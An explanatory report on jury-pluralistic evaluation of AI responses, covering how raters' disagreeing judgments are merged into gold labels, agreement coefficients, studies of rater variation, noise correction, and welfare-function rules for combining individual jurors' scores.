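# Jury-pluralistic evaluation: scoring AI responses against people who disagree

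## How human ratings become a benchmark score

Jury-pluralistic evaluation is a way to score AI responses against the judgments of people who disagree with one another. The evaluator keeps each person's judgment separate, decides openly whose judgments count and how much, and then combines them by a stated rule. Machine learning researchers usually instead merge people's judgments into one answer treated as correct, then check how often a system gives it.

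A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, so that researchers can compare systems on the same material. The correct answers to arithmetic problems can be calculated, but for other questions, such as whether a comment is insulting or a chatbot's reply is helpful, researchers have to rely on people's judgments. This report calls those people raters (they are also called annotators, coders or labellers in the research literature) and calls each thing they judge an item. An item may be a comment, a request to a language model, or a request together with the model's response.

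### From several ratings to one label

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to pick the lock on their own front door, and the chatbot explains. Five raters score the harmfulness of the reply from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful). They give it 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5.

The benchmark's makers now want a single value from the five ratings. They could take the mean, 2.6, or the median (the middle rating), 2. They could also count every score of 3 or more as a vote for "harmful" and take the majority, which makes the reply harmless by three votes to two. Whichever rule they pick, they store the result as the item's gold label, the label treated as correct from then on. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (Basile, Fell and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the ordinary way to produce a "gold standard", in which researchers reconcile disagreements by hand or aggregate them, then compare a model's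 predictions with the result.

The next step is to score a model against the gold labels. If the model sorts replies into harmful and harmless, it earns a point for "harmless" and nothing for "harmful", although two of the five raters would have chosen "harmful". Its accuracy is the share of points it earns. For numerical ratings, the score is often the average distance from the gold label, so the merging rule can change which model scores better. Suppose one model rates the lock-picking reply 2 and another rates it 3. The second is closer to the mean of 2.6, but the first matches the median of 2 exactly.

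Many benchmarks still aggregate their raters' judgments. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, called aggregation the most widely adopted way of handling differences between raters. *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models* (2025) had five raters judge each item, then used their mean score as the human reference for ratings and the majority's choice for two-way questions. It also reports results separately for items with more and less agreement, which many benchmarks do not. *BabelSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark covering 13 language settings, used a language model to produce its labels and then had people check a sample. Ten raters judged each sampled response, and a label needed more than five votes to win. The majority matched the benchmark's label on 82.7% of the sampled responses, with 5–5 ties counted as failures to match.

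### Why researchers merge ratings

There is a good reason to combine several people's ratings. Raters get tired, misread instructions and click the wrong button, but if their mistakes are independent, the combined rating is wrong less often than a single rater is. If each rater is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a majority vote of five is right about 94% of the time, and a majority vote of eleven almost 99%. The typical random error in an average also shrinks with the square root of the number of raters, so using four raters instead of one halves it.

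*Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) compared experts' ratings with those of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for small payments. In one task, workers read news headlines and rated how strongly each expressed anger, fear, joy and other emotions. A single worker's ratings correlated with those of experts at 0.42 on average, while one expert's ratings correlated with the other experts' at 0.58. Averaging ten workers' ratings raised the correlation to 0.67, and four workers were enough to match one expert, except for fear, where even ten fell slightly short. The 7,000 ratings cost two dollars in total.

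In the same study, crowd workers caught an error in the expert labels. They had to decide whether "president" in a passage meant the head of a company, of the United States or of another country. Their majority vote differed from the expert gold label on just one of 177 passages. That passage was about the Egyptian president visiting Libya, but the experts had labeled him a company executive, and the workers voted nine to one against that label.

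Object recognition is the best-known success. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes how the makers of ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, asked Mechanical Turk workers whether each candidate image showed a given object. They added an image only if a convincing majority said it did. The number of votes needed depended on the category. It might take five people to confirm that an image showed a Burmese cat, but far fewer to confirm that it showed a cat. When the organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five errors.

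Averaging ratings into a score assumes that the raters' errors are independent and that a correct answer exists. The errors have to be independent because averaging doesn't remove a mistake that most raters share. Both assumptions are reasonable for Plank's example "Does this image contain a bird?" In her contrasting example, "Is this comment toxic?", two attentive people can read the same words, understand the instructions and still answer differently. Hiring more raters only gives a more precise estimate of which answer is more common in the pool, and the benchmark then records that answer as correct.

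### Agreement as a test of quality

Researchers did check whether their raters agreed. The simplest check is the percentage of items on which two raters give the same label, but some of that agreement is luck. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a 2008 survey of the subject, give an example in which two raters sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. They agree on 70. Across both raters, 35% of the labels are "statement" and 65% are "request", so two people handing out labels at random in those proportions would agree on 0.35² + 0.65², or 54.5%, of the utterances. An agreement coefficient compares the agreement beyond luck with the most that was possible beyond luck:

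(0.70 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) ≈ 0.34

So 70% agreement, which sounds respectable, turns out to be about a third of the way from chance to perfection.

Krippendorff's alpha is a more general coefficient built on the same idea. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and it can treat the gap between a 1 and a 5 as a larger disagreement than the gap between a 1 and a 2. Its formula is 1 − D<sub>o</sub>/D<sub>e</sub>. The observed disagreement, D<sub>o</sub>, is the average difference between two ratings of the same item. The expected disagreement, D<sub>e</sub>, is the average difference between two ratings drawn at random from all the ratings, regardless of item. Alpha is 1 if raters always agree, 0 if ratings of the same item differ as much on average as ratings drawn at random, and negative if they differ more.

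By a convention from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts, agreement values above 0.8 meant good data and values between 0.67 and 0.8 allowed tentative conclusions. In their survey, Artstein and Poesio admit that choosing an adequate level is "little more than a black art". They say more firmly that low agreement means either that some of the raters are wrong or that the labelling scheme does not suit the data. They compare such raters to witnesses whose contradictory accounts leave others unsure what happened. The comparison is sensible when there is a fact to establish, but it leaves out raters who understood the task, made no mistakes and simply hold different views. Artstein and Poesio also note that agreement does not guarantee truth, since two observers can share a prejudice.

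In practice, a low agreement coefficient looked like a defect to repair. According to *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015), people usually blamed a badly defined task or badly trained raters, and responded by writing longer instructions. One set of guidelines from 2002 told raters to assume that geographic relations never change. Under that rule, a sentence saying that Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital" counted as placing her in the capital, even though she had just left it. Aroyo and Welty argue that such rules raise the coefficient without improving the labels, because raters end up choosing options they may not believe. The coefficient also justified the standard practice they describe, in which a single rater labelled the vast majority of examples, often over 90%, and several raters labelled the same examples only in a small portion used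 to calculate agreement.

Raters can also disagree a great deal on particular items even when the overall coefficient is decent. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) re-examined human ratings behind benchmarks for software engineering. In one benchmark, three raters scored summaries of computer code on three criteria, with an overall alpha between 0.50 and 0.75. Among the items with the least consensus, alpha was near zero or below. Some of that drop is automatic, since sorting items by consensus always produces a group with little of it. The share of items with full consensus is more informative. All three raters gave the same score on between 30% and 64% of items, depending on the criterion.

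### Choices inside a gold label

Someone who downloads a benchmark normally gets only the gold labels. These don't show whether the raters were unanimous, evenly split or overruled, or what rule settled a split.

Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026), in *Same Output, Different Gold*, audited a benchmark whose full rating record had survived. The task was to mark personal information, such as names and phone numbers, in 24,939 customer-service texts in six languages. Two raters marked nearly every text independently. A third pass was supposed to settle their disagreements, but it skipped some, and in 98.7% of those cases the pipeline kept the first rater's version. No released description of the benchmark mentioned this default, which supplied the gold label for 10.6% of all texts and 16.5% of the Arabic ones.

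The audit could test how this affected scores because experts had re-marked a sample of 2,628 texts from scratch. The experts' labels differed from the gold labels on 22% of these texts. The gold labels exactly matched the first rater's on 83.4% of the texts and the second rater's on 76.1%, while the experts' labels matched each rater's on about 70.5%. Kulshreshtha and colleagues then scored each rater's markings as if they were a system's output, using F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that falls when an output misses correct passages or marks wrong ones.

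| Markings scored | Against the original gold labels | Against the expert labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 91.62 | 86.67 | 4.95 |
| Second rater | 88.79 | 86.79 | 2.00 |

The markings are the same in both columns, but the first rater leads by almost three points under the original labels and is level with the second under the expert labels.

This evidence is limited because the outputs came from people, so the effect on scores for AI models could be larger or smaller. The first rater's lead is also partly circular, since the gold labels were often the first rater's own labels. Kulshreshtha and colleagues tried to remove the circularity by looking only at texts where the gold label was copied from neither rater, but only 135 remained, too few to draw a conclusion. I am most struck by how mundane the disagreements were. The raters mostly agreed on what counts as personal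 information and differed over boundaries, such as whether a title is part of a name. If an unrecorded default can move scores by several points on a question like that, there is little reason to trust unrecorded defaults on questions about harm or offence.

A gold label can also hide the choice of which raters to hire. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used a dataset in which two crowd workers and two experts had each compared the same pairs of model responses. To avoid breaking ties, it kept the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. The crowd's label still differed from the experts' on 23.6% of these pairs, and the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2%. On the full dataset, the experts disagreed with each other about half the time, so a tie-breaking rule was needed. The share of pairs with opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending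 on the rule.

Still, the six models in the dataset ranked in the same order under crowd and expert labels. Opposite errors on individual items can cancel in a total, so either group may be good enough for ranking a few well-separated models. Jha warns against relying on this. He estimates that changing the raters would alter the order of a ten-model ranking 86% of the time and a twenty-model ranking almost always, though he extrapolates from only six models. A ranking also doesn't help someone who needs the right label for a particular item.

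### The jury

The idea behind the jury proposal is that somebody's judgment will prevail whatever the designer does, so the designer should choose openly whose. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposed this for classifiers, programs that sort items into categories such as toxic and not toxic. Its system learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would label a new comment. Whoever deploys the system chooses the makeup of a jury, perhaps giving more seats to women and Black raters because they are frequent targets of online harassment. The system then reports the jury's probable verdict, along with the dissent. *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which Gordon co-authored, extended the idea to testing language models. It calls a benchmark "jury-pluralistic" if it measures each juror's view of a response separately and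 combines those views by an explicit rule.

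## What is lost when ratings are merged into one label

Merging several ratings into one gold label discards how close the vote was, who was in the minority, and whether the same people are in the minority every time. These losses are separate, since a benchmark's makers can publish the vote counts without showing who voted which way.

### Ten raters who split 6 to 4

Suppose ten people label 100 chatbot replies as harmful or harmless, and they split 6 to 4 on every reply. All 100 are contested items, meaning raters differ substantially on them. The majority's choice, "harmful" for some replies and "harmless" for others, becomes the gold label.

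If the same four of the ten raters dissent on all 100 replies, the other six always match the gold label and those four never do. The same vote counts could also come from a minority that rotates evenly. Each rater would then dissent on 40 replies and match the gold label on the other 60.

The gold labels are identical in both cases, and so are the soft labels, which record the share of raters who chose each option for an item but not who they were. Researchers can score a model by the distance between its predicted split and the soft label, but a model that predicts every split correctly gets a perfect score in both cases. Krippendorff's alpha, the agreement coefficient from the previous section, is also the same because it depends on how each item's ratings are spread, not on who gave them. The cases differ only in the individual ratings, the full table of who gave which rating to which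 item.

| | Same four always dissent | Dissent rotates evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Split on each reply | 60% to 40% | 60% to 40% |
| Average match with the gold label | 60% | 60% |
| Highest match for any rater | 100% | 60% |
| Lowest match for any rater | 0% | 60% |
| Agreement between two raters | 100% within a camp, 0% across camps | About 47% for a typical pair |

A content filter that reproduces the gold labels perfectly has 100% accuracy on the benchmark, whether the minority is fixed or rotates. If the same four of the ten people are always in the minority, they disagree with the filter every time, while the other six always agree with it. If the minority rotates, all ten agree with the filter more often than not.

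*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) describes a study in which 13 radiology experts diagnosed 427 images. No expert agreed with the majority on more than 89% of the images, so the majority labels didn't fully represent any of them.

Merging ratings into one label hides how close the vote was, which affects how a score should be read. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) trained classifiers on HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts that three crowd workers each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. The standard classifier matched the majority label on 69% of test posts, but its accuracy was 80% on posts where the raters were unanimous and 58% where they were not. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since a 2–1 majority could easily have gone the other way with three different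 raters. On posts where raters had split between "hate speech" and "offensive", the classifier also gave its wrong answers an average probability of 71%. Someone with only the majority labels could calculate the 69% but not the other figures, because they wouldn't know which posts the raters had disagreed on.

### Why raters disagree

Whether any of this information is worth keeping depends on why raters disagree. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, traces disagreement to the material, the task and the raters. It also separates random variation from systematic variation, which a model could learn to predict.

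Slips are the least interesting cause, and nobody loses anything if a majority vote removes them.

Unclear instructions leave raters answering different questions. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, mention a study of image labels in which raters disagreed over whether a picture of a bird counts as a bird, so even "Does this image contain a bird?", the previous section's example of a question with a plain answer, can be ambiguous. They also describe an experiment in which some people judged whether an outfit matched a description, and others judged whether it broke a dress code based on the same description. People were less willing to say that an outfit broke the code than to say that it had the prohibited features, presumably because a violation has consequences for somebody. Raters who don't know the purpose of a task have to guess at it, and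 may guess differently.

Other items are ambiguous no matter how clear the instructions are. In Plank's example, someone asks "Hey. Everything ok?" and gets the answer "I'm just mad at my agent." A rater who has to label that answer yes or no could defend either choice.

Finally, two people can understand an item the same way and judge it by different values. HateXplain contains some evidence of this, because its raters also highlighted the words that justified their labels. Muhumuza and colleagues looked at posts where the raters had split between "hate speech" and "offensive". In 58% of the pairs who chose different labels, the raters' highlighted words overlapped by more than half, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. They seem to have noticed the same thing but disagreed about whether it counted as hate speech. The evidence is suggestive at best, though, since a careless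 rater could highlight an obvious slur and pick between the two labels at random.

Plank introduced the term "human label variation" for the differences between raters' labels that remain once errors are set aside. It covers ambiguous items, uncertain raters, real differences of opinion and questions with several correct answers. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right.

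The distinction is hard to apply, and even specialists can disagree about why an item's labels conflict. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had two language researchers classify items with conflicting labels as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The two researchers' agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.47 on one task down to 0.02 on another, barely better than chance.

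### Guidelines that ask for one standard or many

A benchmark's makers can remove much of the disagreement by telling raters which standard to apply. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call guidelines "prescriptive" if they set one standard for everybody and "descriptive" if they invite each rater's own view. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and gave each group different instructions for labelling the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. The last column of the table gives Fleiss' kappa, another agreement coefficient that corrects for chance agreement.

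| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement in the first group, because most ratings fell on one side. People who received the short definition disagreed about as much as people who gave their personal opinion, and on mostly the same posts. Raters agreed more only when they received the detailed guidelines.

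The detailed guidelines didn't necessarily change anyone's mind about what is hateful, because the raters were reporting whether a post broke someone else's rule. A social media company needs these judgments when it trains a filter to enforce its own policy, and in that setting disagreement is a sign that a rater made a mistake or that the policy has a gap. But it's the wrong design for finding out what people think. A jury working under prescriptive guidelines would look nearly unanimous, and whoever wrote the guidelines would choose the standard.

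Röttger and colleagues think dataset makers should choose whether annotators apply one standard or give their own opinions, though they don't regard either design as better in general. If the makers don't choose, the labels neither follow one standard nor record a range of opinions that anyone could interpret. A split vote could then mean that people hold different values or that some of them misunderstood the rule.

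### The objection that disagreement is mostly noise

If most disagreement comes from slips and misreadings, then keeping individual ratings mostly preserves mistakes, and a majority vote is the right way to remove them. Good evidence supports part of this objection to keeping ratings separate.

Abercrombie and colleagues asked crowd workers to label the same items twice, two weeks apart. Sixteen people finished both rounds of four tasks, judging whether posts were offensive, whether texts were positive or negative, whether one sentence followed from another, and whether an expression referred to something. On average, a worker gave the same answer both times on only 74% of items, and two different workers agreed on 67%.

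Workers agreed with each other on 67% of items and with their own earlier answers on 74%. If all disagreement came from random inconsistency, these two rates would be equal, so only the gap between them has to be explained by stable differences between people. Inconsistency could in principle account for 26 of the 33 percentage points of disagreement between workers.

The study is small and deliberately used items on which earlier raters had disagreed, so people are probably more consistent on ordinary material. Changing an answer isn't always a mistake, since someone may read an ambiguous sentence differently two weeks later. The gap was 6 points for offensive language but, unexpectedly, 14 points for whether one sentence follows from another, which researchers usually treat as the more objective question.

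Errors can also be mistaken for reasonable differences of opinion. *VariErr NLI* (2024), a study of judgments about whether one sentence follows from another, had four raters explain their labels for 500 items and then review their own explanations and one another's. It concludes that label variation often hides errors. Keeping every rating unchecked would preserve those errors along with the real differences.

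### Estimating how much is noise

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) introduced a quantitative way to answer this objection in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, a year before *Jury Learning*. They estimate how often raters depart from their own settled opinions, correct the votes for this inconsistency, and test a system against the corrected opinions.

Gordon and colleagues define a rater's primary label as the label the person would give most often if they could rate the same item many times, attentively and with no memory of their earlier answers. They call the probability that a single rating differs from the primary label p<sub>flip</sub>, shortened here to p.

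Repeated questions make it possible to estimate p. Suppose a rater answers the same yes-or-no question twice. The two answers differ if exactly one of them departs from the primary label, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). If r is the observed rate at which raters contradict themselves, then

r = 2p(1 − p), which gives p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Few datasets ask each person about each item often enough to calculate this for each person. Gordon and colleagues therefore pool items with similar votes, assuming that people are less consistent on close calls than on obvious ones. Their main dataset, from Google's Jigsaw unit, contains 1.8 million online comments, each rated as toxic or not by four to ten people, and includes 100,696 repeated ratings. On comments that 55% to 60% of raters had called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so p is about 17.6%.

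The next step is to correct the vote. Take a comment that six raters called toxic and four called non-toxic. The "toxic" votes come from people whose primary label is "toxic" and who answered accordingly, plus people whose primary label is "non-toxic" but who departed from it. If q is the true share of people with the primary label "toxic", then

0.6 = q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p

Solving for q gives (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 2 × 0.176), or about 0.65. The corrected split is 65 to 35.

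The correction is small because departures happen in both directions and mostly cancel. Of the 40 percentage points of "non-toxic" votes, about 29 come from people who really hold that view and about 11 from people who usually say "toxic". But about 6 points of the "toxic" votes come from people who usually say "non-toxic". So raters can be quite inconsistent while a substantial minority still disagrees with the majority. On a more lopsided item, where the minority's share of the vote is no larger than p, the method attributes that whole share to inconsistency and treats the item as unanimous.

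Finally, Gordon and colleagues build a new test that compares a system's single decision on each comment with ten labels drawn at random in the corrected proportions. A system that calls the example comment toxic would score about 65%, compared with 100% against the gold label.

For the many datasets with no repeated questions, p can be estimated instead from a table of ratings with a row for each rater and a column for each item. Singular value decomposition, which recommender systems use to predict what films a person will like, summarises the table with a small number of patterns and predicts each person's ratings partly from those of people with similar records. A perfect predictor of primary labels would be wrong only where a rating differed from the rater's primary label, so its error rate would equal p.

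Real predictors also make errors for other reasons, and Gordon and colleagues partly compensate by counting errors only on the ratings the predictor was trained on. On the Jigsaw comments, this gives an average p of 16.3%, compared with 12.2% from repeated questions. However, if someone's views are stable but unlike anyone else's, the predictor gets their ratings wrong, and the technique treats those errors as inconsistency.

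### Results by task

Gordon and colleagues applied the method to an imaginary "oracle", a classifier that always gives the majority's answer. The oracle's score against gold labels is perfect by definition, but its score under the new method shows how many people would still disagree with it.

One measure for toxic comments is ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher toxicity score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The other tasks use accuracy. In the table, the uncorrected column takes every rating at face value, and the corrected column allows for inconsistency.

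| Task | Gold labels | Uncorrected ratings | Corrected ratings | Source of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (ROC AUC) | 1.0 | 0.697 | 0.734 | Repeated questions |
| Credibility of news articles | 100% | 49.1% | 62.6% | Matrix decomposition |
| Adult content on web pages | 100% | 79.1% | 79.5% | Repeated questions |
| Meaning of a word in context | 100% | 98.7% | 99.7% | Matrix decomposition |
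| Object in an image | 100% | 90.1% | 91.1% | Matrix decomposition |

If all disagreement were noise, the correction would bring every score back to perfect. It nearly does for word meanings, so majority vote was a sound choice for the "president" task in the previous section. It barely raises the score for toxic comments. The credibility score improves most, but that result is based on only 50 articles, and nearly four in ten ratings would still disagree with the oracle.

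The best-known result, a fall from 0.95 to 0.73 on toxic comments, compares two different systems. The best published model scored 0.95 against gold labels, and the oracle scored 0.73 on the new test. A single real model, a popular design from a public competition, fell about as far, from 0.973 against gold labels to 0.726 on the new test.

Gordon and colleagues describe the oracle's scores as the highest any classifier could reach. This is true for accuracy but not necessarily for ROC AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks comments. The oracle outputs only yes or no, so a classifier that output the share of people who find each comment toxic could rank comments more finely and get a higher ROC AUC.

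Recall, the share of all "toxic" opinions that fall on comments the oracle also labels toxic, was only 0.494. So even after the correction, about half of the "toxic" opinions were about comments that the majority had judged non-toxic, and the gold labels don't record them.

The figures depend on how p is estimated. With matrix decomposition, the oracle's ROC AUC on toxic comments is 0.806 instead of 0.734. Gordon and colleagues checked the method on 577 Jigsaw items that some people had rated at least three times, using each person's most common answer as their primary label. Correcting single ratings brought the oracle's accuracy 27% closer to the value calculated from these primary labels, and its ROC AUC 36% closer. Most of the error remained, so the corrected scores are rough estimates, but they are still strong evidence that disagreement about toxicity is not mostly noise.

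### What the method cannot separate

Repeating a question detects inconsistency, but a person can be consistent for many reasons. Someone who misunderstands the instructions will often misunderstand them the same way next time, and the method counts that as a settled opinion. Fleisig and colleagues mention Venezuelan image labellers who made apparent "errors" because some Spanish words cover slightly different objects from their English translations. These labellers were neither careless nor expressing values about the images. In the table's image results, raters' settled answers about everyday objects still left the oracle nine points short of perfect, and different values about cars and birds are unlikely to explain that gap.

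The method also handles ambivalence crudely. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that their test gives no credit for the label a person chooses less often. A fact-checker who calls an article misinformation on six days out of ten might accept either decision, but the test would credit only "misinformation."

The larger limitation for a jury is that the corrected test discards raters' identities. The method uses them to estimate p, but then produces only a soft label for each item, with much of the noise removed. If the ten raters who split 6 to 4 never contradict themselves, a perfect copy of the gold labels scores 60% on the corrected test, whether the same four people always dissent or the dissenters change from item to item. Gordon and colleagues' score therefore reflects how close the vote was, but doesn't show which raters were in the minority.

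### Whose views a majority vote drops

*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) gives direct evidence that individual raters differ from the consensus in consistent ways. Participants judged emotional scenarios on 17 dimensions. The researchers split each person's scenarios into two random halves and calculated how that person's ratings typically differed from the consensus in each half. These differences correlated at 0.66 between halves, compared with about zero when the researchers shuffled the raters' identities. Some of this consistency could be habit, since a person who always gives high ratings will also differ from the consensus consistently, but the correlation would not appear if different people dissented at random each time.

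Experts can also split into groups that consistently disagree. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists used the same scoring guide, but their agreement coefficients ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across eight criteria, well below the 0.40 that researchers typically treat as a minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where reliable ratings are most important.

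The psychiatrists' scores differed in consistent directions, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, they described different approaches to their work: putting safety first, keeping the patient engaged, and taking account of culture. The average of their scores is a compromise that perhaps none of them would endorse. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each approach is, but their disagreement shows that hiring experts won't necessarily produce one right answer.

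Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, measured how well majority labels represented each rater. They used eight tasks from three datasets on hate speech, sentiment and emotion, and calculated each rater's agreement with the majority label, corrected for chance, on the items that person had rated.

On a few tasks, such as recognising joy, the majority label represented most raters about equally well. On others, it represented many raters poorly. Agreement was below 0.3 for 27 of the 82 raters on disgust and for more than 450 of the 1,481 on sentiment. Some of these raters were probably careless, and this analysis can't rule that out. But each rater's own vote counted towards the majority, and the sentiment items had only about four raters each, so these raters differed from everyone else more than these scores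 reflect.

The sentiment dataset also recorded raters' backgrounds. White raters' agreement with the majority label averaged 0.42, and Black raters' averaged 0.37. The difference is statistically significant but small compared with the standard deviation within each group, which was about 0.26. Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant. This is modest evidence that the majority vote favoured White raters, and much stronger evidence that it represented some individuals far better than others.

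Fleisig and colleagues find a similar pattern across the research they review. In one study, race helped predict disagreement about hate speech, but gender and education did not. People's social media use and whether they considered toxic content a problem were very helpful predictors. A benchmark that published average ratings for a few demographic groups would therefore still miss a lot of disagreement.

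Data cleaning can make things worse for raters who are consistently in the minority. Many cleaning methods assume that each item has one true label and estimate a rater's reliability largely from how well their answers fit the consensus. If the same four of ten raters were always outvoted, they would look like the least reliable in the group, however careful they were.

In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 raters, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority group, who sometimes answered at random. The two groups had different true opinions on some items. As the share of these items grew, a simple majority vote and four more elaborate methods became steadily worse at recovering the minority's opinion but remained accurate for the majority.

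NUTMEG, the method Ivey and colleagues propose, estimates a separate answer for each group and each rater's tendency to answer at random. In a simulation, its estimates of raters' reliability correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a widely used method that assumes one true label. The simulation favours NUTMEG because everyone in a simulated group holds the same opinion, while real groups are more mixed. A benchmark's makers would also have to know in advance which groups matter. Still, the result shows that a cleaning method can remove noise and keep dissent, provided it doesn't treat every departure from the majority as an error.

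### Releasing individual ratings

Prabhakaran and colleagues argue that dataset makers should publish individual ratings and let each user decide whether and how to combine them. They distinguish four levels of detail that a release can have, and each lets users answer different questions about the vote.

| What the makers release | How close was the vote? | Do the same people keep dissenting? | What are the dissenters' backgrounds? |
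|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels only | No | No | No |
| Soft labels | Yes | No | No |
| Individual ratings under anonymous codes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Individual ratings with information about raters | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The strongest argument for releasing individual ratings is that nobody can reconstruct them from a merged label. Anyone who has the ratings can quickly calculate a majority vote, a mean or a soft label, so users who want gold labels lose nothing if the ratings are released instead.

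This argument is part of a wider movement called perspectivism, which holds that differences between raters are information worth keeping. Cabitza and colleagues distinguish a weak version from a strong one. Weak perspectivists collect ratings from many people but may still combine them into one label per item, so a careful majority vote can count as weak perspectivism. Strong perspectivists keep the separate labels throughout training and testing. The strong version is still uncommon in testing. Plank and, two years later, Fleisig and colleagues observed that even researchers who trained models on individual ratings mostly evaluated them against majority labels.

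Publishing detailed information about raters alongside their ratings can make them identifiable, especially if they belong to a small group. Fleisig and colleagues also warn that collecting more opinions from minority groups gives them extra work, perhaps with little benefit. Rating hate speech can also harm raters, since they may have to read abuse aimed at their own community. Muhumuza and colleagues, who want members of the targeted groups to rate such posts, say that this requires at least fair pay, clear warnings and mental-health support.

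Individual ratings would be even more useful if raters answered some questions more than once, because others could then estimate how much of the dissent is noise. Researchers rarely report how consistent their raters are. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 relevant ones that did. The repeated questions and individual ratings need to cover only part of a dataset. Plank suggests releasing individual ratings even if only for a small subset. That would be enough to check for a fixed minority, as long as the same people rated many of the same items.

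## What makes a benchmark jury-pluralistic

Sorensen and colleagues' 2024 definition of a jury-pluralistic benchmark requires both individual people's ratings and a rule for combining them into one score. The ratings show who disagrees with whom, but an evaluator needs the rule to decide which of two responses is better.

### The definition

Let x be a request and y a response to it.

- The jury is a set of n people, J = {j<sub>1</sub>, …, j<sub>n</sub>}, whom the benchmark's makers want to represent.
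- Each juror has a juror function, j<sub>i</sub>(x, y), which gives a number for how good that person finds response y to request x.
- A welfare function, w, combines the n numbers into one: w(x, y) = w(j<sub>1</sub>(x, y), …, j<sub>n</sub>(x, y)).
- A benchmark is jury-pluralistic if its makers measure each juror explicitly and reward responses for which w is high.

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot for a joke about their own religion to use in a wedding speech. Reply A is a sharp joke and reply B is a gentle one. Ten jurors score both from 1 to 5, where 5 is best.

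| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Each of jurors 1–6 | 5 | 3 |
| Each of jurors 7–10 | 1 | 4 |
| Mean | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Lowest score | 1 | 3 |

The replies tie if w is the mean, but B wins if w is the lowest score. Sorensen and colleagues suggest a family of welfare functions that runs from the mean to the lowest score, but their definition doesn't require any particular one.

Nobody can ask every juror about every new response, so the definition allows estimates. A model could approximate a juror function by training on that person's ratings or by using a statement the person has written. Sorensen and colleagues would ideally have people validate the results, and they consider the amount of data needed for each juror the approach's main limitation.

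They also point out that jurors may use the rating scale differently. A juror who never scores above 2 would keep every reply's lowest score at 2 or below, even for replies that juror likes.

The formula applies w to one response at a time, so it can't distinguish the fixed minorities described in the previous section from minorities whose members change. Suppose a model gives 100 replies like reply A, and six jurors score each one 5 while four score it 1. Under the lowest-score rule every reply gets a 1, so the model averages 1 whether the same four people are unhappy every time or the unhappy four rotate. If the evaluator first averages each juror's scores over all 100 replies and then takes the lowest average, the model still gets 1 with a fixed minority, but it gets 3.4 with an even rotation because every juror averages 3.4. The order of the two steps makes no difference when the rule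 is the mean, but a benchmark's makers have to state it when they use any rule that favours the least satisfied jurors.

### Benchmarks that fail one of the conditions

The most familiar failure is a pooled average that doesn't show individual people's judgments. On LMArena, a popular website for comparing language models, users see two models' answers to their own prompt and pick the better one. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model one quality score and uses the difference between two scores to predict how often one model beats the other.

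*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) constructs two populations that produce the same leaderboard under this method. Each population ranks six models, a to f. In the first, 60% of people rank them a, b, c, d, e, f and the other 40% rank them in reverse. In the second, ten equal groups each have a different, more mixed ranking. Every head-to-head vote comes out the same in both populations, so a, b and c are the top three in each. Those three include everyone's favourite in the second population, but in the first they are the three least favourite models of 40% of people.

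That example is hypothetical, but real votes can also diverge a lot. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) recalculated the site's rankings separately for votes in different language families. Grok-4, one of the top five models worldwide, fell to 52nd based on votes in Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew.

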